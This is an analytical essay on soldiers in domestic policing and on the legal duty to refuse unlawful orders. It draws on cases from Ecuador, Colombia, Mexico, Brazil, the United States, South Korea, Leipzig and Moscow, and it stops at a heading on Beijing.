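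In Ecuador, President Daniel Noboa declared an "internal armed conflict" by Decree 111 on 9 January 2024, hours after gunmen took over a television studio during a live broadcast. He named 22 gangs as terrorist organizations and ordered the armed forces to neutralize them. This goes further than lending soldiers to the police because it invokes wartime rules, which permit more force than policing rules do. Whether an armed conflict exists depends on how intense the violence is and how well organized the groups are, not on a presidential decree. Ecuador's Constitutional Court has refused to accept the claimed conflict as grounds for later emergency decrees.

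Noboa had not withdrawn the declaration by the end of 2025. He needed it less by then, because in April 2024 voters had approved a constitutional amendment that lets soldiers support the police without a state of emergency. Soldiers remain subject to criminal law, and in December 2025 a court convicted members of an air force patrol of forced disappearance. The patrol had detained four boys in Guayaquil whose burned bodies were later found.

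### The case for using soldiers

Governments argue that criminals outgun the police or have bribed them. A local officer with a pistol and a modest salary can do little against a cartel with military rifles, and some officers work for cartels. Soldiers have better training, transport and communications, and often face stricter discipline.

In a 2012 survey of 19 Latin American countries cited by Blair and colleagues, 78% of respondents thought soldiers should help to combat crime. The researchers also interviewed 49 civil society leaders from violent districts of Cali, Colombia's third-largest city, and only two opposed military patrols. One leader told them that many citizens were "more afraid of the police than of criminals themselves".

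These are good reasons to distrust the police, but they don't show that soldiers can do the work better. Soldiers usually have no training in criminal investigation, and a gang can wait for a patrol to leave.

### The Cali experiment

In 2019 Cali's government planned military patrols in two of the city's most violent districts, under a programme called Plan Fortaleza. Blair and Weintraub, who describe the experiment in *Little evidence that military policing reduces crime or improves human security* (2023), persuaded the city and the army to choose at random which blocks to patrol. Soldiers patrolled 214 of the two districts' 1,254 blocks. Another 765 neighbouring blocks were used to test whether effects spread, and the remaining 275 were the comparison group.

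Teams of six to eight soldiers with assault rifles worked on weekday evenings from 30 September to 18 November. They checked identity papers, searched people, set up roadblocks and talked to residents. The army had planned visits of about 30 minutes to each block every six days, but the average visit lasted 11 minutes. Police continued to work in the area.

| Outcome | Patrolled blocks compared with the comparison group | Strength of the finding |
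|---|---|---|
| Recorded crime during the patrols | Almost no difference | Fairly strong; the study could have detected a small change |
| Recorded crime in the six weeks afterwards | 69% higher, or about 24 more crimes in total | Weak |
| Residents' reports of seeing crime afterwards | Moderately higher | Fairly strong |
| Households that said they were victims of crime | Almost no difference, during or after | Fairly strong |
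| Reports of police abuse during the patrols | 3.7 percentage points higher | Weak |

The two findings marked "weak" pass the usual statistical test but fail a stricter one, which compares each result with what other random choices of blocks could have produced. It is therefore safer to conclude that the patrols did not reduce crime than that they increased it.

Only 10 of 2,085 people surveyed during and just after the programme reported abuse by soldiers, while 72 reported abuse by police, so the patrols also don't support the simple argument that soldiers abuse civilians. Blair and Weintraub suggest that the patrols gave police more opportunities for misconduct, since Colombian soldiers can detain suspects but must leave arrests to the police. However, civilian monitors accompanied the soldiers, and troops may behave better when someone is recording what they do.

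A defender of military policing could reasonably object that 11 minutes is too short to deter anyone. Blair and Weintraub answer that most such operations are similarly brief, but accept that a longer programme might have had different results. Cali's gangs are also small and fragmented, so the experiment is weaker evidence about places where a cartel controls whole towns.

CESED (2025), a policy paper from a Colombian research centre that Weintraub directs, describes the Cali study as the only randomized evaluation of military patrols. It also cites earlier research that links military policing to more homicides. Those earlier studies were not randomized, and governments tend to send soldiers where the danger is already greatest, as with Europe's street patrols.

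### Complaints and disappearances in Mexico

Research on Mexico has the same difficulty but covers a whole country over a longer period. *The Consequences of Militarized Policing for Human Rights* (Flores-Macías and Zarkin, 2024) combined data on military deployments with human rights complaints. According to Inkstick's *Use of Force Part I*, the study found that bringing soldiers into policing led to a 150% increase in complaints against federal security forces.

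A complaint is not proof of abuse, and a town that receives hundreds of soldiers will have more encounters to complain about. But complaints can also understate abuse, because frightened witnesses may stay silent. In a shorter account, *Are Militaries More Respectful of Human Rights Than the Police?*, Flores-Macías and Zarkin attribute the increase to the military's participation in policing but warn that the result may not hold outside Mexico. The contrast with Cali is plausible because soldiers there worked alongside monitors for seven weeks, whereas Mexican soldiers fought cartels for years with little outside supervision.

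One Mexican case led to the region's main legal standard. On 29 December 2009, armed men in military-style uniforms took three members of the Alvarado family from a farming community in Chihuahua, where the army was part of a joint operation against organized crime. Two days later a relative found the pickup truck of one of the missing women in the yard of a state investigation agency. The relative testified that staff told her it "belonged to the soldiers". The three were still missing when the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided *Alvarado Espinoza v. Mexico* in November 2018.

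Mexico argued that military uniforms did not prove that soldiers were responsible, because criminals in the area often wore them. The Court agreed that organized crime was a serious threat, but it held Mexico responsible after also considering witness statements and years of international warnings about disappearances linked to the army.

Because soldiers and police train for such different work, the Court reasoned, public order should normally be a job for civilian police. It set four conditions for using soldiers:

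- The deployment must be exceptional, temporary and no larger than the situation strictly requires.
- Soldiers must support civilian agencies and work under them, and may not take over criminal investigation.
- Legal rules and protocols must govern their use of force, and they must have training in those rules.
- Competent and independent civilian authorities must supervise them.

The Court added that ordinary courts, not military ones, must hear complaints of human rights violations. The joint operation in Chihuahua had no rules that made it exceptional or temporary, and the authorities had referred the Alvarado case to the military justice system.

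PBI Mexico's *Alvarado Case* notes that the judgment came while Mexico was debating the creation of its National Guard. Congress then put most of the Court's conditions into the 2019 transitional article, which required any use of the armed forces for public security to be extraordinary, regulated, supervised, subordinate and complementary. The Guard is now difficult to reconcile with the judgment. Mexico can argue that the Guard's members have police training and form a police force, but a permanent force of military personnel under the defence ministry is neither exceptional nor temporary.

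Brazil's operations fit the first condition better because each has its own decree and end date. But they conflict with the rule on courts, because a 2017 law sends soldiers accused of killing civilians during these operations to military courts.

### Article 142 and the "moderating power"

Brazil's first constitution, imposed by its emperor in 1824, gave him a "moderating power" above the other branches. The republic abolished this power in 1891, but the army kept intervening in politics and ruled the country from 1964 to 1985. Article 142 of the current constitution, adopted in 1988, makes the armed forces responsible for defending the country, guaranteeing the constitutional powers and, at the request of any of those powers, guaranteeing law and order.

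Supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro read Article 142 of Brazil's constitution as restoring the moderating power and giving it to the military. In their view, if the Supreme Court takes over decisions that belong to the president, the armed forces must restore the balance, because Article 142 assigns them to guarantee the constitutional powers. Brasil de Fato reports that Bolsonaro's allies relied on an opinion by Ives Gandra Martins, a well-known jurist. Bolsonaro himself presented this reading to his ministers in April 2020, according to OnCuba News' *Tribunal Supremo de Brasil rechaza tesis sobre intervención militar*.

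Fux's best reply to the reading of the armed forces as a neutral referee is that Article 142 puts them under the "supreme authority" of the president. In a dispute between the president and the Court, they would therefore take orders from one of the parties. Fux interprets the guarantee of the constitutional powers as protection for all three branches against outside threats, such as an armed uprising.

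Fux also relies on the debates of the assembly that wrote the constitution. In 1987 General Euler Bentes Monteiro warned the assembly that a constitutional right to intervene would place the armed forces above the state. Ricardo Fiuza, who drafted the section on the military, likewise denied that "law and order" gave the forces supremacy over the other powers. This history is less clear than Fux suggests. Continentino and Figueiredo (2026), in *Poder Moderador e Forças Armadas*, note that the military lobbied successfully to keep the phrase, and that Fiuza admitted drafting his report with help from three army colonels. The officers may have wanted more freedom than the assembly thought it was giving them. Still, an ambiguous phrase is weak support for so large a power, and Continentino and Figueiredo also reject the reading that grants it.

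In April 2024, Brazil's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the military's mission does not include a moderating power between the executive, legislature and judiciary (Supremo Tribunal Federal, 2024). The left-leaning party that brought the case had also wanted to confine the armed forces' constitutional missions to three formal emergency procedures. Justice Fux refused, because Article 142 allows soldiers to help with public security in other situations too.

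### The commanders in December 2022

The most serious test of this reading came before that ruling. Bolsonaro lost the October 2022 election to Lula, and his supporters camped outside army bases to demand that the military intervene. That December, Bolsonaro discussed ways to reverse the result with the heads of the armed forces. Police later found a draft decree that would have declared a "state of defence", one of Brazil's formal emergencies, on the pretext of correcting the election.

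The commanders of the three services responded differently.

| Commander | Response, according to the evidence at trial |
|---|---|
| General Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, army | Testified that he told Bolsonaro the army would not take part |
| Lieutenant Brigadier Carlos de Almeida Baptista Junior, air force | Testified that he refused, and would not even accept a copy of a draft that stopped Lula from taking office |
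| Admiral Almir Garnier, navy | Offered his troops to Bolsonaro, according to Baptista Junior; Garnier denied it |

Baptista Junior testified that Freire Gomes, the other commander who refused, had warned Bolsonaro that he might have to arrest him. Freire Gomes denied threatening an arrest and said he had only warned the president of the legal consequences.

In September 2025 a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro, Garnier and six others by four votes to one. It sentenced Bolsonaro to 27 years and three months and Garnier to 24 years. Fux dissented, voting to acquit both men, even though he had written the leading opinion against the moderating power. He thought the Court lacked jurisdiction and found the evidence against Bolsonaro insufficient, but he did not dispute the rule in his earlier opinion.

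Baptista Junior told police that the coup would probably have gone ahead if the army's commander had agreed. This is the opinion of one participant, an officer with an interest in how he is remembered, but it is believable because the army is by far the largest service and the navy could hardly have held the country alone. Bolsonaro also lacked support abroad and in much of the political establishment, so the officers' refusal may not have been the only thing that stopped him.

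Freire Gomes and Baptista Junior did not entirely reject a political role for the military. In November 2022 they had joined Garnier in a public statement that defended peaceful protest and described the armed forces as a "moderating" presence at important moments in Brazil's history. The army also let the camps outside its bases remain. Weeks later, the two commanders refused to use force against an elected government, but they did not publicly report the president's proposal. Officers who refuse to use force can therefore protect a constitution even when their view of their own place in it is ambiguous.

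### Does policing encourage guardianship?

In Brazil, the phrase "law and order" in Article 142 of the constitution is the basis for ordinary security missions, and Bolsonaro's supporters used the same phrase to call for a military takeover. Freire Gomes testified that a law-and-order operation was among the measures Bolsonaro raised with the commanders. When a crowd stormed the presidential palace, Congress and the Supreme Court on 8 January 2023, some officials suggested that Lula order such an operation. He instead put a civilian in charge of security in the capital, and later said that handing control to the generals would have served the people who wanted a coup.

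The best evidence that policing by soldiers affects the public's attitude to military rule comes from Cali. Blair and colleagues surveyed 7,921 residents and business owners two to three months after the patrols ended. Support for a military coup in response to high crime was 4.8 percentage points higher on both patrolled and neighbouring blocks than in the comparison group. About half the people on those blocks thought such a coup could be justified. Residents of patrolled blocks were also somewhat more willing to bypass the legal system to deal with crime. The soldiers seem to have gained support even though the patrols had not made residents safer.

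This finding deserves some caution because the researchers had not listed the hypothesis about military rule in their plan before the experiment, which makes a chance result more likely. The patrols did not increase support for a coup against corruption, and they had no detectable effect on votes for right-wing candidates. Agreeing with a survey question is also very different from supporting soldiers who have surrounded a parliament.

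Guardianship could also lead to police work, if an army that sees itself as the nation's guardian is more willing to take on policing or if politicians find it harder to refuse such an army a role. Brazil's history is consistent with this, but weak police forces and high crime are other possible explanations, and one country's history is not enough to separate them. Years of law-and-order operations did not make the commanders of Brazil's army and air force willing to join Bolsonaro, and Mexico has relied on soldiers for policing since 2006 without a coup attempt. The Cali study surveyed civilians, so it does not show whether police work makes officers more willing to take power.

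## Must soldiers refuse unlawful orders, and what do they risk?

General Freire Gomes commanded Brazil's army when he told Bolsonaro that it would not take part. Most soldiers who doubt an order are far more junior, and they may have only minutes to decide. American military law requires soldiers to obey lawful orders and punishes them for carrying out obviously criminal ones. Many orders are neither clearly lawful nor obviously criminal, and a soldier who receives one has to guess how a judge will later rule.

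### The duty to obey

The Uniform Code of Military Justice is the criminal law of the American armed forces. Article 90 makes it a crime to willfully disobey a "lawful command" from a superior commissioned officer. The maximum penalty is death in wartime, and otherwise five years' confinement and a dishonorable discharge. Article 92 covers general orders, regulations and other lawful orders, with lower maximum penalties. National Guard members under a governor's command answer to their state's military code instead.

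Both articles punish only the disobedience of *lawful* orders, so a soldier who refuses an unlawful one commits no offence under them. But the Manual for Courts-Martial, the rulebook for military trials, lets courts infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful. The highest military court has said that "a subordinate disobeys an order at his own peril". Mirasola, in *Domestic Military Deployments After Trump v. United States*, notes that military duty is a broad category, which includes anything reasonably necessary to accomplish a military mission or to maintain a unit's discipline.

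Courts may not presume that a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime, is lawful. For any other order, the soldier on trial has to show that it was unlawful. A military judge decides the question, normally after the soldier has already obeyed or refused, according to MLTF's *FAQs on refusing illegal orders* (2025), a guide for troops from the National Lawyers Guild's Military Law Task Force. (The guide notes that a Pentagon instruction allows each service member to possess a single copy of it.)

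A soldier who commits a crime by obeying an unlawful order has a defence under the Rules for Courts-Martial, unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Obeying is therefore safer whenever an order's lawfulness is in doubt, because an understandable mistake about the law excuses a soldier who obeys but not one who refuses.

### Calley and the person of ordinary sense

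That standard is best known from the prosecution of Lieutenant William Calley, who led a platoon into the Vietnamese village of My Lai on 16 March 1968. American soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people there, and in 1971 a court-martial convicted Calley of murdering at least 22 of them. Calley testified that his company commander, Captain Ernest Medina, had ordered the men to kill everyone in the village. Medina denied giving that order, and another court-martial acquitted him.

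The judge at Calley's trial told the jury that obeying an order would be no excuse if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known it was unlawful. Calley's lawyers argued on appeal that this was unfair to soldiers of below-average intelligence. They wanted soldiers excused unless even a person of the "commonest understanding" would have known the order was illegal.

In *United States v. Calley* (1973), the Court of Military Appeals upheld Calley's conviction. Judge Robert Quinn reasoned that the choice of test made no difference, because even the least intelligent soldier in Vietnam would have known he could not kill infants and unarmed captives. Chief Judge William Darden dissented, preferring the more lenient test because the army trains soldiers to obey at once and combat gives them little time to reflect.

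Darden had a point about training, but My Lai was a poor example to support it. Calley's crime was so obvious that the case is also of limited help with less extreme orders. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual also focuses on obvious crimes. As quoted in POGO's *Fact Sheet Refusing Unlawful Orders*, the manual requires troops to refuse "clearly illegal orders to commit violations of the law of war", and gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example. These examples offer little guidance to soldiers policing a protest in the United States, because that is not war.

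### One deployment, three orders

Suppose a president sends an army battalion to a city to protect federal buildings. The governor objects, and lawyers disagree about whether any statute allows the deployment. A private in the battalion might receive any of three orders.

| Order | If she obeys | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the city | Very little risk of prosecution | A court-martial would probably convict her |
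| Detain protesters who block a federal building | Having followed orders would probably excuse her, unless she knew the order was unlawful | The result depends on how a judge later reads the statutes |
| Fire on a peaceful crowd | She could face a murder charge, and the order would be no defence | She commits no offence |

An order to deploy is the hardest kind to refuse. In 1995 Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia and argued that the deployment itself was illegal. A court-martial convicted him and sentenced him to a bad-conduct discharge. The military appeals courts would not decide whether the deployment was legal, because they considered that a political question for the president and Congress. In 2006 the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia found nothing wrong with that approach.

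Illinois persuaded the Supreme Court that the president had probably federalized its Guard unlawfully. A Guard member who had refused to report might have been equally right about the law and still been convicted by a court-martial, because military judges tend to leave such questions to others. She would also have had to decide whether to report long before the Court ruled.

The legality of the order to detain protesters depends on questions lawyers have disputed for decades, such as whether the Insurrection Act applies, whether the president has a protective power, and whether guarding a building counts as executing the laws. Even the Military Law Task Force, which supports soldiers who refuse, describes only an "arguable duty" to refuse to help the police when there is no insurrection, and says legal technicalities make such orders hard to assess.

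Mirasola would call more of these orders patently illegal. He thinks, for example, that an order for active-duty troops to enforce the law at the southern border plainly violates the Posse Comitatus Act. He is right if no statute or exception arguably covers the order. But such orders usually come with a legal justification. In Los Angeles, the Pentagon told the troops that they could lawfully control crowds around federal property. Judge Breyer needed a three-day trial to decide otherwise, so a private could hardly be expected to reach that conclusion on the spot.

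His other example, an order to protect federal workers at a polling place, is stronger. A separate statute makes it a crime for federal officials to station troops at the polls unless the troops are needed to repel armed enemies. A soldier who knew of that rule could see whether an armed enemy was there. A court ruling can also remove doubt. If Breyer's injunction had taken effect, soldiers who knew about it would have found it harder to claim they thought crowd control was lawful.

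The private can recognise an order to fire on a peaceful crowd as unlawful without legal research, because it directs her to kill people who threaten nobody. It would be unlawful however any dispute about the president's authority was resolved. She may find it harder to tell whether the crowd is peaceful. An officer who wanted her to shoot would probably tell her that someone in the crowd had a gun, and from the back of the line she might not be able to check. If she honestly and reasonably believed the officer, she might have a defence.

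A soldier who doubts that an order is lawful can take other steps before refusing it. The Military Law Task Force suggests raising the concern with a commander, which may lead to a transfer to other duties, or complaining to an inspector general or a member of Congress. These steps are useful before a deployment, but they take too long for a soldier who has just been told to detain somebody.

### Germany's Soldiers Act

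Section 11 of Germany's Soldiers Act allows a soldier to refuse an order that violates human dignity or serves no official purpose, and requires him to refuse one that would involve committing a crime. A soldier who obeys a criminal order is guilty only if he recognized the crime or if it was obvious from what he knew, which is close to the American test.

The act differs from American law mainly in how it treats mistakes. A German soldier who refuses an order because he wrongly believes that it violates human dignity or has no official purpose can escape responsibility only if he could not have avoided the mistake and could not reasonably have used legal remedies instead. Articles 90 and 92 contain no comparable protection for an American who refuses a lawful order.

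German courts have also given more weight to conscience. In 2003 Major Florian Pfaff refused to work on military software because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. The Federal Administrative Court cleared him of disciplinary charges in 2005, citing his constitutional freedom of conscience and serious doubts about the war's legality. The American courts in New's case would not consider whether his deployment was legal.

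### When the president is immune and the soldier is not

In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court held that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers and at least a presumption of immunity for their other official acts. To overcome the presumption, prosecutors must show that the case would not intrude on the executive branch's authority and functions.

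Mirasola expects courts to treat a domestic deployment as an official act, because it is nearly always based on some statute or constitutional theory. The Posse Comitatus Act exists to limit how presidents use the army, so a court that took the ruling literally would probably find that a prosecution intruded on executive functions. Mirasola thinks Congress's constitutional power to regulate the armed forces is a good argument against this result, but he doubts that the current Supreme Court would accept it.

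The ruling doesn't mention the people who carry out a president's orders. The government could argue that they need immunity too, because a president can do little without them. Some appeals courts already extend judges' immunity to people who carry out court orders, and an officer might claim similar protection as an arm of the president. But the Supreme Court has repeatedly treated presidents as a special case. *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982) protected them completely from damages suits over official acts, but a companion case refused the same protection to White House aides. *Mitchell v. Forsyth* (1985) refused it to an attorney general who had been acting on national security.

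The case for treating presidents differently seems stronger, but it would mean that a president could order a crime without fear of prosecution while a soldier who obeyed could still go to prison, because the president's immunity doesn't make the order lawful. Mirasola argues that the strong presumption that orders are lawful makes little sense once the president has less reason to avoid giving criminal ones.

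He considers several ways to reduce the problem. Military judges could become less deferential. The courts in New's case worried about soldiers who use disobedience to challenge national policy, but a soldier who refuses to break a criminal statute is upholding a policy Congress has already set. Soldiers could also argue in court that they must refuse because they have no immunity of their own. Or they could cite Army doctrine, under which they should reject and report illegal, unethical or immoral orders. Joshua Braver, the Wisconsin law professor, interprets this to mean that officers should disobey orders that are "manifestly illegal or unethical" and report their disobedience.

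Mirasola doubts that many soldiers will take these routes. A president could promise pardons in advance, and in 2025 the administration fired the most senior military lawyers. Pardons cover only federal crimes, so a state could still charge a soldier with murder. However, *In re Neagle* protects federal officers who did no more than their duty required.

His argument is most worrying for grave crimes such as an order to kill. For ordinary violations of the Posse Comitatus Act, the risk of prosecution was already very small before *Trump*, since the only known prosecutions were of two officers in 1879. Most of the pressure on soldiers to obey comes from rules much older than the immunity decision.

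### The 2025 video and Senator Kelly

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all military or intelligence veterans, released a video addressed to troops. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, a retired Navy captain, told them, "You can refuse illegal orders." According to Cronkite News (2026), the video arose from criticism of National Guard deployments in American cities and of deadly strikes on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean.

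Kelly's sentence states the law correctly, but it omits the difficulty that soldiers who refuse an order must hope a judge later agrees with them. His comments on a particular case were better supported. Asked on CNN about reports that American forces had carried out a second strike to kill survivors of an attack on a boat, he said it seemed to be a war crime and that he would have refused the order. If the reports were accurate, that order would closely resemble the Law of War Manual's shipwreck example.

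President Trump accused the six lawmakers of sedition "punishable by DEATH", as PBS reported. Kelly faced more legal risk than the others because only he had served long enough to formally retire from the military, and retired officers who draw military pay remain subject to military law. On 5 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth censured him for undermining the chain of command and counselling troops to disobey lawful orders. Hegseth also started proceedings that could reduce Kelly's retired rank and pension, and warned that further statements could lead to prosecution. A grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, according to a headline carried by WKBW's *Judge blocks Pentagon from punishing Kelly for military video*.

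Kelly sued, and in February Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia temporarily blocked the punishment. The government had relied on cases that give service members weaker free-speech rights for the sake of discipline. Leon answered in *Kelly v. Hegseth* (2026) that no court had ever applied those cases to retired personnel, let alone to a senator who helps oversee the military. OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly's punishment* (2026) reports that the Justice Department appealed later that month. Two of the three appeals judges seemed likely to side with Kelly at a hearing on 7 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight* (2026). The appeal still appears undecided.

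Leon's reasoning helps retired officers who want to tell troops about the law, but it would be much less help to a serving sergeant who made the same video. It did not settle whether any deployment or boat strike was lawful.

### What troops say they would refuse

The University of Massachusetts Amherst's Human Security Lab surveyed 818 active-duty troops between 13 and 30 June 2025, while soldiers and Marines were in Los Angeles. The researchers reported in The Conversation (2025) that 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% didn't know, and 2% had no comment. UMass Amherst (2025) summarizes the survey as showing that 80% understand their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law. That figure matches the share who gave none of those three answers, so it probably includes people with different ideas of which orders are unlawful.

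Far fewer troops rejected particular orders. OpenVoiceNews' *U.S. Troops Navigate Duty Amid Illegal Orders* (2025) reports that the survey asked which actions were so obviously unlawful that respondents would have to disobey.

| Action | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Shooting unarmed civilians | 45% |
| Starving a civilian population | 43% |
| Detaining people in inhumane conditions | 38% |
| Torturing prisoners | 37% |
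| Firebombing a city | 35% |
| Indefinite detention | 35% |
| Forced deportation to a third country | 34% |
| Forced deportation without due process | 27% |

Alarmingly, fewer than half chose the first item, the crime in Calley's case. But the troops who left it out didn't say they would shoot, and some may have imagined circumstances that the question didn't mention. The researchers also asked a more direct question, about an order to drop a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, and got a similar result. Of the troops who saw that question first, 69% said they would obey.

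The figure fell to 56% among troops who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. Reminding respondents that shooting civilians violates international law also raised their willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. This suggests that training could make refusal more likely, although refusing an order in a questionnaire is much easier than refusing one in front of an officer.

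The survey also provides little information about orders to hold back or detain a crowd, the most likely kind of doubtful order at home. In their own words, some respondents said they would disobey an order to oppress American civilians or carry out deportations. Some would refuse by confronting their superiors, others by asking questions, creating a diversion, leaving without permission or "becoming violently ill". The last two could bring separate charges, because absence without leave and faking an illness to avoid duty are military crimes. Asking an officer to explain an order is usually safer, and may delay it long enough for someone to reconsider.

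## How often has refusal by soldiers stopped repression or a seizure of power?

Nobody counts how often soldiers refuse orders. Historians know of the cases in which refusal changed something or an officer went on trial, but they probably never hear of most others. In the known cases, refusal has helped to stop several seizures of power, usually when crowds or politicians also opposed them. It has failed when the government had enough time and troops to proceed without those who refused. South Korea is the best documented recent case, because its courts have spent two years examining who gave which orders and who obeyed.

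### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 22:27, after a long fight with the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly. His martial law commander banned all political activity, and police blocked the Assembly's gates. The constitution allows a majority of the Assembly's 300 members to require a president to end martial law, so Yoon needed to keep the votes for ending it below 151.

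Special forces soldiers were to reach the Assembly by helicopter, but they needed permission to fly over Seoul. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flights were for. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) puts the resulting delay at 40 minutes. By 23:40 at least 280 soldiers had arrived, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Legislative aides and other citizens had barricaded the building, and the soldiers smashed windows to get in.

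Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who led the Army Special Warfare Command, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to "break the door down right now" and drag out the people inside (The Star's *South Korea's Yoon gave orders to 'drag out' MPs during martial law*, 2024). At about 1:00, 190 members voted unanimously to end martial law. Eighteen of them came from Yoon's own party (Council on Foreign Relations' *Separation of Powers Defeats Imperial Presidency in South Korea*). The troops withdrew, and Yoon lifted martial law at about 4:30.

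Won, a law professor at Seoul National University, names several officers besides Kim who delayed or declined.

| Officer | Order | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun, Capital Defense Command | Bring lawmakers out of the Assembly | Told troops to wait and not to cross Seogang Bridge |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other military lawyers | Search the National Election Commission and seize its servers | Objected that this would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act |
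| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, lawyer for the Army's 1st Corps | Set up a joint command room with the police | Advised that the order was illegal; the corps sent no troops |
| Lieutenant Colonel Kim Hyung-ki | Drag out lawmakers and disperse the crowd | Responded passively |

Soldiers sent to the election commission wasted time at a nearby convenience store, eating instant noodles until the Assembly had voted, according to The Korea Times (2024).

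Kwak's part is less clear. In OPB's *After trying to impose martial law, South Korea's president faces an impeachment* (2024), he says that dragging lawmakers out was clearly illegal and that he did not relay the order. But Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, who led a brigade under him, testified that Kwak called between 12:50 and 1:00 a.m., relayed the order and said the soldiers could cut the electricity if necessary (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). Both men had reason to shift the blame. Kwak halted the entry after field commanders told him "We cannot proceed", so the decisive reluctance may have come from his subordinates.

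### How much did the refusals matter?

Colonel Kim's 40-minute delay of the helicopters probably mattered most. Without it, they might have landed at about 23:00, when many lawmakers were still on their way, and the soldiers would have had two hours to empty the chamber instead of about 80 minutes. Kim applied an ordinary rule that flights over the capital must state their purpose, so he did not have to decide whether martial law was constitutional.

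The delay would have achieved little if the lawmakers had stayed at home or the crowd had let the soldiers through. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, acting chief justice Moon credited the quick vote both to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their jobs passively (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*). A criminal court later gave the same two reasons why soldiers of the Capital Defense Command did not use direct force, as the journalist 최 (2026) reported in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형...1심 "여인형 18년·이진우 15년*. The courts did not try to separate the two causes, which would be hard to do. Soldiers who meant to use force could have broken through the barricades, which gave reluctant soldiers an excuse to stop.

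The vote also gave them a lawful reason to leave. In 1952 a South Korean president had ignored a similar resolution. *Testing Democratic Resilience* attributes the different result in 2024 to how citizens, soldiers, police and officials received the vote.

Yoon's planning also helped his opponents. The court that convicted him found that the plan was not very sophisticated and included efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. He might have succeeded with the same soldiers if he had put them around the Assembly before announcing anything. Most mobilized personnel went along or stood by passively rather than openly refusing, according to prosecutors (Financial News' *Special Counsel for Insurrection Seeks Heavy Sentences for Military Leaders*, 2026).

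### The verdicts

In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The ruling on his appeal is due on 26 January 2027 (홍, *그날 이후 '법정의 시간', 어디까지 왔나*, 2026). In a separate case, he received a 30-year sentence for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, and an appeals court cut that sentence to 23 years on 4 December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

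Courts have also punished officers who stopped short of carrying out the worst orders. Five senior commanders received prison terms of nine to 18 years in September 2026 (The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles*, 2026). Kwak received the lightest sentence. The judges credited him for cooperating with investigators, but found that he had played the leading part in sending troops into the Assembly to stop the vote. General Park An-su, the martial law commander, received ten years, and the judges counted in his favour that he had forbidden the special forces to use tasers and blank rounds. Lee, the brigade commander who testified against Kwak, had received ten years in August. The same court acquitted two other officers because it doubted that they had shared the aim of the insurrection (Financial News' *Kim Hyun-tae, former 707th Special Mission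 Group commander, sentenced to 12 years*, 2026).

Won lists the police chief, Cho Ji-ho, among those who resisted, since he did not help to arrest lawmakers. But he had sent the police to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court removed him for trying to keep lawmakers from reaching the chamber (Associated Press' *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025). A criminal court sentenced him to 12 years in prison.

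Colonel Cho, who stopped his troops at the bridge, became something of a national hero, but a special prosecutor indicted him in August 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*, an earlier special prosecutor had declined to charge him because his response was passive or amounted to a refusal. The new team pointed out that he had sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and had not withdrawn them at once when he was ordered to remove lawmakers. His lawyers say that he first took the deployment for an unannounced drill and then deliberately held the troops back.

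A conviction might encourage officers to refuse sooner, but it might also convince them that an officer who has started to obey gains nothing by stopping. Cho may benefit from a Supreme Court ruling of 19 November in the case of former prime minister Han Duck-soo. According to *'내란 우두머리' 1심 무기징역 윤석열…한덕수는 파기환송* (한, 2026), the justices required strict proof that a defendant aimed to subvert the constitution at the time of each act.

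### Leipzig and Moscow

On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government. The authorities had assembled thousands of police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many marchers expected to be shot at. Some militiamen had failed to report for duty. The acting head of the local party, Helmut Hackenberg, called Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer in time, and told the police not to intervene. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

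Nobody gave a final order to fire in Leipzig, though people often cite it as a case of soldiers refusing to fire. The size of the crowd and doubts about whether the militia would obey made giving the order look dangerous. If that is why no order came, the expectation of refusal did more to prevent shooting than refusal itself. This kind of restraint is hard to detect because it consists only of somebody's decision not to give an order.

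In Moscow in August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, surrounded by tens of thousands of supporters. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's elite assault unit, were unwilling to storm the building, some tank crews switched to Yeltsin's side, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Many officers later claimed to have refused orders, but their accounts conflict about who did so first, and they had good reason to exaggerate once the coup had failed.

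An army that has held back once may not do so again. Two years later, in October 1993, Yeltsin was in a dispute with that same parliament, and army tanks shelled the building on his orders. Well over 100 people died in the fighting in Moscow.

The plotters in Moscow in 1991, Brazil in 2022 and Seoul in 2024 all needed to succeed quickly, and a few days or hours of reluctance among the forces they relied on were enough to make them fail. In Brazil, the commanders of the army and air force refused to join a president who had lost an election.

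### Beijing and the replacement of unwilling troops

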